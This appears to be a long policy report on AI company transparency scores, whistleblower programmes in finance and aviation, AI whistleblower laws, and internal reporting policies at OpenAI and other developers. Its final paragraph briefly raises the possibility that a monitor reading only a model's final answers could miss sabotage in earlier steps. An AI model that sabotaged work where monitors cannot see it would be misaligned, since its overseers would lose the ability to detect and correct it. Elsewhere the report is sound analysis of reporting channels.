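The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If they are right, publishing a ranking will bring the worst large companies up to the middle but give them little reason to disclose more after that. The ranking has not yet brought xAI up to the middle, as it scored 14, the same as Midjourney.

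### What a point is worth

Every indicator counts the same. A company earns one point for naming its computing provider and one for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results. OpenAI and DeepSeek have nearly equal totals, 35 and 32, but they disclose very different things:

| Share of points earned | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | 0% | 44% |
| Information about the model itself | 0% | 75% |
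| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |

A researcher who wants to study how models work would learn more from DeepSeek's disclosures, while someone worried about misuse would learn more from OpenAI's. The total scores are of little use to either. Weighting the indicators could help, but the index's researchers would then have to decide whether a disclosure about carbon emissions matters more or less than one about cyberattacks.

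Companies can also earn points by disclosing that they don't do something. IBM got one for stating that it has no mechanism for detecting text written by its models, and it got points on three questions about human-made training data by explaining that it hadn't acquired any. A company can likewise earn points by disclosing that it has no whistleblower policy or no body that reviews models before release. Rewarding these disclosures makes sense in a measure of transparency, since outsiders learn something they need to know, but it means that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a developer was careful.

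*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) argued that the first edition measured how well companies documented a commercial product rather than how transparent they were. The objection has some force, because a group that releases its data and code for anyone to inspect could lose points for lacking the usage policies and user statistics of a large business. Developers who release their models' weights have nevertheless scored higher on average than other developers in every edition, though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights and scored poorly in 2025. Lambert later reviewed the 2025 indicators, which give credit for releasing the code needed to reproduce a company's tests.

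Most of the detailed answers come from the companies, and outsiders can't easily check a figure such as IBM's training cost. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the results. The index publishes the answers and the reasons for each score, so a reader who suspects favouritism towards IBM can look for points it didn't deserve.

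### Disclosure while commitments multiplied

Companies signed several codes during the years the index covers. IBM, which has the highest score, lists seven voluntary commitments to governments in its report, including the White House commitments and the G7 code. But other companies that made commitments scored far lower.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the White House commitments in July 2023, three months before the index's first edition. Their average score was 38.0 in 2023, 49.6 in 2024 and 38.4 in 2025. AI21 Labs, the only non-signatory scored in all three editions, gained 41 points over the same period. These figures make it unlikely that the commitments caused a large, lasting increase in disclosure, but one non-signatory is too few to show that they held disclosure back.

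The index is also an imprecise test of the White House commitments, because it scores companies on disclosures they didn't promise, such as their training data and computing costs. Disclosures they did promise, such as safety evaluations, are a fairer test. Of the six signatories in the 2025 edition, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for testing risks before releasing a model and publishing the results when it came out. The other three, Amazon, Google and Meta, may have published results later or in a form that the researchers found inadequate. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published tests of their models' capabilities.

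Asking companies directly how they secure model weights seems to have led to more disclosure than the White House commitments did. In the White House study, 11 of 16 signatories scored zero on weight security. In 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the index earned its point for describing how they prevent theft. The two studies used different companies and criteria, but Wan and colleagues report that some companies made new disclosures in response to the index. Anthropic and Google both answered the question about weight security, even though they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

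Companies that signed at least part of the EU code of practice scored 11.2 points higher on the index than those that didn't, or about 4 points higher if IBM is excluded. The code can't explain this gap, because it came out in July 2025, after companies had prepared their reports. But it may have affected what some companies write. Google, for example, added harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the code, to the risks in its safety framework. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write the code, but the finding that it had not yet increased disclosure does not favor the code.

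Training data may provide a better test of the effect of legal pressure. Companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the size and contents of their data, the lowest share for any major topic. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers matched their 2025 questions to the EU's template for that summary. If scores on those questions rise in the next edition while scores on computing power stay low, the law will be a more likely cause than a general increase in companies' willingness to disclose.

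## Reporting and advice channels in finance, aviation and universities

The Foundation Model Transparency Index can show whether an AI company discloses its whistleblower policy, but not whether the policy works. Other industries offer better evidence. American companies, financial regulators and aviation authorities have received millions of reports, and researchers have studied the effects of some of these channels.

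### Company hotlines

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required public companies in the United States to let staff report accounting concerns anonymously. Many companies hire an outside firm to run the hotline. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that the largest of these firms, NAVEX Global, had handled for more than 1,000 companies. They could see each report's subject, how much information it contained and how often managers had opened it, but not its text or any names.

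| Subject | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, harassment and other staff matters | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery or falsified records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

Congress required the hotlines for accounting complaints, but fewer than one report in a hundred is about accounting. An AI company's hotline could likewise receive many complaints about managers and almost none about dangerous models, so the total number of reports would be a poor measure of safety.

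Stubben and Welch found that companies that received more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were lower. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), on CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier draft of their study, which covered just over 900 companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

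This may seem backwards, since reports are about problems. But the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = problems × share of problems that staff report

Suppose one company has 10 problems and its staff report 80% of them, while another has 20 problems and its frightened staff report 20%. The first company gets 8 reports and the second gets 4, although the second has twice as many problems. Managers at the first company also have a chance to fix most of their problems before anyone sues.

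Stubben and Welch favour this explanation, but their data can't rule out that good management led to both heavy hotline use and fewer lawsuits, even if nobody learned much from the reports. The companies that used their hotlines most were more profitable, and among large companies, those with weaker corporate governance used them less. The study also compared heavily used hotlines with little-used ones. It can't show what happens when a company first opens a hotline, because the law had already required all of these companies to have one.

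Some managers worry that encouraging internal complaints will lead to more complaints to regulators. The 2018 draft found no evidence of this. But accounting reports became a smaller share of the total after 2010, when Congress began offering money to people who took such concerns to a regulator. Some staff may have reported to the regulator instead, or other kinds of report may have grown faster.

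### How the SEC programme works

That money comes from a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It has three parts: confidentiality, legal protection and payment. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the terms of payment, which work as follows:

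1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information about a possible breach of securities law. They can do so anonymously through a lawyer.
2. The information leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million.
3. The whistleblower applies for an award, and the SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

The SEC fined the medical device maker Zimmer Biomet $30 million over kickbacks in Brazil and paid a former surgeon who had reported them $4.5 million, or 15% of the fine. Awards depend on the money collected, so a whistleblower can do everything right and still receive nothing because the wrongdoer hasn't paid, as happened in one case in 2025.

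The SEC pays whistleblower awards with money from penalties in other cases, and the awards don't reduce what defrauded investors get back. It can cut an award if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay.

Dodd-Frank also forbids employers to retaliate, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC (SEC, *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress*, 2021). An employee who is fired after telling only a manager can't rely on this law, though other laws may help.

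Companies are not allowed to stop people from contacting the SEC. The SEC took action against Guggenheim Securities because its compliance manual required staff to get approval before speaking to any regulator. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), it brought 11 such actions that year, and J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements with its clients. Since the programme began, the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reporting but only five over retaliation. Retaliation is probably harder to prove, because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal.

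| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | 108 | $564 million |
| 2024 | About 25,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | $60 million |

Part of the growth in tips came from two people, who sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without them, the total rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000 between those years. The SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, but its staff still have to sort through the tips. The ratio of awards to tips isn't a success rate, since an award can come years after the tip.

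### Does paying whistleblowers deter fraud?

Awards show that the SEC found some tips useful, but the programme could have a larger effect on companies that nobody reports. Managers may behave better if they know that any colleague could earn millions by exposing them. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count undetected fraud.

Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* describes a study in which Philip Berger and Heemin Lee used the F-score, which estimates from a company's financial statements how likely it is to have misstated its accounts. They needed a comparison group, since Dodd-Frank applied to the whole country at once. Seventeen states had already passed laws that rewarded people for exposing securities fraud by companies in which state pension funds had invested. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for those companies than for companies no such law had covered.

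Berger and Lee analysed more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, using the F-score, a measure of the likelihood of accounting fraud. Exposure to a state law lowered the score by 12% between 2008 and 2010. Among companies that first faced whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank, it fell by up to 22%. Audit fees did not change significantly.

This evidence is stronger than the hotline study's because companies didn't choose whether the law applied to them. But a company's F-score might also fall because its managers learned to hide fraud better. Dodd-Frank changed many other rules at the same time, and some may have affected the two groups differently. The study also can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of the protection and confidentiality that came with them.

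Whistleblowers can also help after an investigation has begun. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports on a study of enforcement cases in which researchers classified only 13 of 148 whistleblowing cases as involving "tipsters". Whistleblowers in the other cases could still explain documents or identify witnesses. In the SEC's whistleblower programme, about 56% of 2021 award recipients had prompted a new investigation, and the rest had contributed to an existing one. An AI regulator would probably need both kinds of help, since anyone who didn't run a company's tests may struggle to understand the records.

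### How many reported internally first

When the SEC's whistleblower programme began, companies feared that staff would bypass internal hotlines to seek a financial award. The SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to report internally, but it can increase the awards of those who do.

About 65 of the 108 people who received awards in 2021 (60%) were current or former insiders. According to the SEC, more than 75% of these insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. That definition would also count someone who said nothing internally but assumed that the boss knew. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, notes that the share had been over 80% in recent years.

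These figures suggest that most successful insiders did not bypass their employers. They are weaker evidence about whistleblowers in general, because they leave out people whose tips led nowhere. They also leave out people whose employers fixed the problem after an internal report, since those people had no reason to contact the SEC.

The SEC then stopped publishing the figure. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) found that the 2022 report omitted it without explanation, along with five other kinds of information that earlier reports routinely gave. Platt argues that protecting whistleblowers' identities can't be the reason, since nobody could identify a person from such totals. The 2025 report doesn't give the figure either. A public programme that depends on other people's disclosures can therefore become less transparent itself, and researchers can no longer check whether staff still try internal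 channels first.

### Reporting honest mistakes in aviation

Rewards and protection from retaliation are suited to cases where one person has done wrong and another knows about it. But many dangers arise from honest mistakes, and the person who made the mistake often knows the most about it. The financial staff Kelley interviewed knew of no formal channel for reporting such mistakes.

American aviation has had such a channel for half a century. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed a fatal crash, but the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. Six weeks later, a TWA flight crashed near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the programme to NASA because it expected people to report more freely to an organisation that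 couldn't punish them.

Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report near collisions, confusing procedures, faulty equipment and their own errors to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If a hazard needs attention, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They may telephone the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and keep no copy. NASA later destroys the original report.

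The returned strip is also the reporter's proof that they filed. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
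4. The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and files a report that evening. The FAA can't get the report from NASA. If a controller tells the FAA about the error, it can investigate, but the pilot can avoid a suspension by showing the strip NASA returned as proof of filing. A pilot who deliberately ignored the instruction could still be suspended. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

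The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, and NASA has since said that it usually receives more than 10,000 a month. Some reports lead to small, visible fixes. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that conflicted with a second chart on which way aircraft should circle. NASA cannot order such changes and depends on others to make them.

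### What aviation reports can show

These reports are good at revealing that a hazard exists, but they can't show how common it is. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023, about 22 times as many. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Both changes reflect the number of flights and people's willingness to report, as well as the level of danger.

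NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports, and FAA's *Business Rules* states that less than 20% of them enter the searchable database. It is also hard to measure how much the system has reduced accidents, because it covers the whole country, which leaves no comparison group, and because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The evidence that it works consists mainly of individual hazards that were fixed after someone reported them.

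NASA (2017) describes it as a system for learning and explicitly not for whistleblowing or enforcement. A report that an airline knowingly skipped maintenance to save money would go to a different channel.

AI developers could use both kinds of channel, but copying the aviation one would create two problems. Its immunity is valuable because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer, and a regulator's promise of leniency wouldn't stop an employer from punishing them. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a failed test might identify the model, the team and even the person who wrote it.

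### Advice before research begins

An advice channel can help earlier, when a project is still easy to change. Universities already require ethics committees to review experiments on people, but these committees look at risks to the participants, not to society. A researcher who trains a surveillance tool on public photographs may not need their approval.

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. It began with an AI grant programme at the university and works in four steps:

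1. Researchers applying for a grant write a short statement about the risks their project could pose to society and how they will reduce them.
2. The grant programme judges the scientific merit of the proposals as usual and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statements and either approves them or discusses changes with the researchers.
4. The university releases the money once the researchers have completed the process.

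Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, who helped create the review, evaluated its first year. The panel considered 41 proposals that year, and its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, misuse of the research, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all said they were willing to submit future projects to it.

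The 58% comes from only 26 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The answers were also self-reported, with no comparison group and no independent check on what the researchers changed. Researchers whose funding depended on the process had a reason to be polite about it, and "influenced" could mean anything from adding a paragraph about risks to running a different experiment. Bernstein and colleagues could have strengthened the evidence by having outsiders compare the proposals with the finished projects.

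Still, the process avoids a weakness of the ACM experiment, in which developers read a code once and got no help in applying it. Stanford's researchers had to apply general principles to their own projects and answer questions from people outside their field. They also had to complete the process to receive funding, which largely removes the selection effect of a voluntary advice service, which would probably attract the researchers who already worry about the consequences of their work.

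An AI company could use the same procedure by giving a team computing power only after a review. The reviewers would need to be more independent than colleagues who want the project to succeed. Stanford's panel could also delay a grant without losing anything, while a company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival.

### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, from intelligence to energy. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews and news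 reports to fill in 58 pieces of information.

The percentages are often ranges because some facts are missing. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of five more is unknown, so the true share is between 50% (15 of 30) and 67% (20 of 30).

| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
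| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Many people had more than one motive. Whistleblowers prefer to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker also considered other people's accounts and what each whistleblower stood to gain. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money doesn't show that rewards are useless. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report, though the evidence on whether money weakens moral motives is mixed.

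Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Most made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said, and a similar share had feared retaliation. They usually reported several times, turning to more independent bodies as earlier ones failed them. An internal channel that responds quickly might therefore prevent some public disclosures, although a company that only wants to avoid publicity could use the same channel to delay them.

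Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of people who had all succeeded in getting attention. The lists leave out people who stayed silent or whom everyone ignored, so the sample can't show what separates those who report from those who don't. They tried to compensate by noting what colleagues who kept quiet had said, but such records were sparse.

Fame also distorts particular figures. Beri and Baker accept that the 13% figure for anonymity is probably too low, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a case more newsworthy, or too low, because people who expected the worst retaliation may never have spoken. Even if the lists were representative, a sample of 30 would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points around a figure of 60%.

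Research on pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that moral motives came first, even though those whistleblowers could earn large rewards. Half of the 26 people in that study reported stress-related health problems. This is one reason Beri and Baker recommend an advice body to help people decide whether they have grounds to report. They also recommend anonymous tips, a well-staffed office, protection from retaliation, and paying whistleblowers at least as large a share of the penalty as the SEC does.

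### Laws protecting AI whistleblowers

No jurisdiction has yet created the full office that Beri and Baker describe, but California and the European Union now protect some AI whistleblowers, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids all frontier developers to retaliate against certain staff who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a data centre engineer who notices that a safeguard is off may not.

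A 2019 EU directive protects people against retaliation for reporting breaches of EU law in many fields. From 2 August 2026, this protection also covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025, before that protection applied. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It is less clear how much it would help an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired them for contacting the AI Office.

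The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, remains a proposal. It would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report to regulators, Congress or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

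| | California SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force for the AI Act since August | Not law |
| People protected | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Staff, contractors, applicants and others | Employees and contractors |
| Reports protected | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers and security lapses |
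| Financial awards | None | None | None |

None of the three pays whistleblowers. California couldn't simply copy the SEC's formula, because the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, which is the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. Even if California waived that threshold and paid the SEC's top rate of 30%, the whistleblower would get at most $300,000, which might not compensate a senior AI researcher for a lost career. EU fines can be far larger, so a share of them would be a much stronger incentive.

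### Dangers that break no law

Like many whistleblower laws, the SEC's programme covers only reports of illegal conduct. A company that misleads investors about its safety tests may have broken securities law, but one that openly releases a dangerous model may not have. The three AI laws differ in how they treat reports of dangerous but legal conduct, as three hypothetical cases show.

In one case, a large developer releases a model without a test that its published safety framework requires. SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, so a safety engineer in California would be protected if they reported the release. To be protected in the EU, the engineer would need reason to believe that skipping the test also breached the AI Act. Under the proposed federal law, they would have to show a breach of federal law or a serious danger that the company had failed to address.

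Suppose instead that the company fully follows its framework, but an engineer finds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 protects the report if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The federal bill would protect a report that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger. The EU directive requires a breach, but ignoring such a danger would often breach the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

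The third case is a chatbot that worsens the delusions of some vulnerable users. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm that accumulates across separate conversations would probably not qualify. Protection in the EU would again depend on whether the company had breached the Act. The federal bill has no such threshold and covers substantial dangers to public health, so it offers the best chance of protection, but only if Congress passes it.

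Under all three, whistleblowers must judge whether a danger is serious enough without knowing whether a court will agree. A confidential advice service could reduce that uncertainty, but SB 53 doesn't require the state or the company to provide one. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual totals of reports from protected staff, which will give the first official count of how often they use the law.

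## Raising concerns inside OpenAI and other AI companies

Most successful SEC whistleblowers raised their concerns with their employer first, so AI companies' internal channels matter as much as the new laws. OpenAI's channel is the best documented. The company published its policy after a dispute over agreements that kept former staff quiet, and expanded it in January 2026. That autumn it dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons that are still disputed.

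### The exit agreements of 2024

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn over several years. The technology news site The Information reports that OpenAI was criticised in May 2024 for requiring departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from speaking badly of the company, to keep their vested equity, the part they had already earned. A researcher who left over a safety problem had to choose between talking about it and keeping that equity. OpenAI has since dropped the requirement.

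OpenAI's confidentiality terms caused a second dispute that July. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that the terms appeared to make staff ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The SEC has punished a financial firm for a similar rule. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator.

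Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind also published an open letter that year, saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. This weakens their case, but it is also what one would expect if the agreements worked. The signatories wanted an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

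OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before its exit agreements made news. For a time, staff could report a danger anonymously while they worked there but risked losing equity if they criticised the company after leaving. A hotline is therefore weak evidence that a company welcomes criticism.

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The timing suggests public pressure played a part. AIWI, which campaigns for published policies, describes Volkswagen and Apple on its *AI Companies* page as other companies that published theirs only after a scandal or outside pressure.

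### How a report travels under OpenAI's policy

The 2024 policy was three pages long, and the version dated 12 January 2026 has 13. Suppose an engineer discovers that a team skipped some of the red-teaming planned for a new model. The report would travel as follows:

1. The engineer tells a manager, human resources, Compliance or Legal, or uses the Integrity Line, anonymously if they wish. OpenAI prefers ordinary conversation where possible. In 2025 it said that the policy also protected contractors from retaliation.
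2. The concern qualifies if it might involve a breach of the law or of company policy, or a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. The engineer must act in good faith but needn't be certain.
3. The Compliance team coordinates the response. It should acknowledge the report within two business days and send an update within 30 days.
4. Gaps in red-teaming count as an "AI safety concern", a category that also includes unsafe outputs and breaches of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities. Subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns and may take them to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
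5. If the report was about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, the company checks on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI forbids retaliation and promises to involve only people with a legitimate need to know. The engineer can also go to a government body, such as the SEC or California's attorney general.

OpenAI's protections for staff who raise concerns outside the company are narrower than they might appear. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they protected staff who disclosed concerns to outsiders, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the strongest answer, "broadly protected", but in its added note it mentioned only agencies that enforce laws. An engineer who relied on that answer and called a safety charity could lose their job. OpenAI also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing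 trade secrets, and a useful account of a model's dangers could easily include trade secrets.

### What the new policy fixed

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with whistleblowing specialists and employment lawyers and made 13 recommendations. In its preliminary assessment of the new version, it found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical.

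| Matter | 2024 policy | January 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles reports | Legal team heavily involved | Compliance coordinates, but its independence is unclear |
| AI safety concerns | Unclear what triggers an independent investigation | Separate category with examples and expert review |
| Replies to the person reporting | At OpenAI's discretion | Deadlines for acknowledgement and first update |
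| Appeal against the outcome | None described | None described |
| Statistics on use and outcomes | None promised | None promised |

The legal team's role matters because a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest. If an investigation showed that OpenAI had broken the law, its lawyers would have to defend the company. Moving coordination to Compliance helps, though AIWI couldn't tell from the policy how independent Compliance is of Legal, human resources and the executives.

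The promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which lets them dismiss someone for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. AIWI found no binding language that would give staff more protection than existing law does. OpenAI hasn't promised to waive lawyer–client confidentiality, so a dismissed employee might be unable to see records of how the company handled their report.

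Some gaps in OpenAI's policy concern SB 53, a California law. The law requires monthly updates to the person who reported, but OpenAI commits to only one during an investigation. AIWI also found no commitment to quarterly reports to directors and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things without having written them down. The policy appears broader than the law in one respect, because it doesn't limit the anonymous channel to staff responsible for critical safety risks.

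The cause of the improvements is unclear, but SB 53 is at least as likely a cause as AIWI's campaign. The law took effect 11 days before the date on the new policy, which links to the attorney general's whistleblowing page. AIWI shared its findings with OpenAI's leadership, but OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy.

### Policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

AIWI's campaign sorts companies into three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy and perhaps a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including how investigations work and whom it protects. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people left the company after making a report.

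In 2025, all six companies AIWI rated reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2. Anthropic later published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs.

| Company | Public policy in January 2026 | Concerns covered, by the company's own account in 2025 |
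|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Breaches of law or of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety |
| Anthropic | Yes, on breaches of its safety framework | All of the above, and misleading claims about its AI |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code of conduct | The same as Anthropic |
| xAI | No | Breaches of law |
| Meta | No, only a general code of conduct | Did not answer the survey |

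Companies and reviewers don't always agree on what counts as a public whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had one and cited Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but the institute recorded no public policy. Meta's code mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute couldn't find a public copy.

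The survey answers should be treated with caution. All four companies in the table that replied chose the strongest option on independence, which says that investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Yet AIWI couldn't establish how independent OpenAI's process was, even after a close reading of its later policy. The less flattering answers are more believable. For instance, xAI said that its policy allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the person's identity, and that it protected people who disclosed concerns outside the company only if they went to a regulator.

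The companies also differed on agreements like those that caused controversy in 2024. Anthropic said its agreements contain no terms that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns. OpenAI said it still had confidentiality clauses that could limit public disclosure, with exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. It had dropped non-disparagement clauses except in specific cases where both sides agreed not to criticise each other.

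The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies, including three Chinese ones, on the content of their policies. Of the eight, three got full marks for protecting staff who go public responsibly after other channels fail or when the danger is imminent, and the other five got zero. All eight scored zero on watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. OpenAI's new check at 30 to 45 days would still fall short of that standard, and a manager who wanted to punish someone quietly could wait until the next performance review.

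Both organisations mostly rate the text of policies. AIWI states that a company could do well on its scale with an ineffective system, as long as the company was open about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and moved xAI from fourth place to seventh. These overall grades are even less suited to judging a reporting channel because they combine six domains, including risk assessment and technical research.

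Outcome data would help more, and companies elsewhere do publish them. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. No frontier developer had done so when AIWI rated them. A common objection is that whistleblowing exposes trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have used this argument when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, according to The Information. The objection has some merit when staff give documents to outsiders, but very little when a company publishes its procedure or an annual count of reports. One company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, declined to name the company while he was still trying to work with it.

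### What staff know and where they can get advice

A published policy is of little use if staff don't know about it or don't trust it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers, and reports that a large share didn't know of their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. Some suspected reporting would be pointless, or even a trap. One former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the company's whistleblowing training.

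In AIWI's anonymous survey, one person wrote that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". These answers show that the fear exists, but AIWI doesn't give the number of people or a percentage for each company. People who talk to a whistleblower support group may also distrust their employers more than their colleagues do.

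AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported inside their company made up more than 90% of the retaliation cases under federal law. That share alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because if nine in ten whistleblowers start internally, they would make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, goes further and tells insiders generally to avoid internal channels, particularly those run by a legal department.

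Lawyers can explain what protection insiders have, but often can't tell whether a technical worry is justified. AIWI runs an advice channel called Third Opinion to help insiders find out. An insider asks a question anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information, and helps choose the independent experts who answer it.

For example, an engineer might ask whether a monitor that reads only a model's final answers could miss sabotage in earlier steps. An expert could answer that without knowing which company was involved. The engineer might learn that the danger is real, or that a standard safeguard already deals with it and there is no need for a confrontation.

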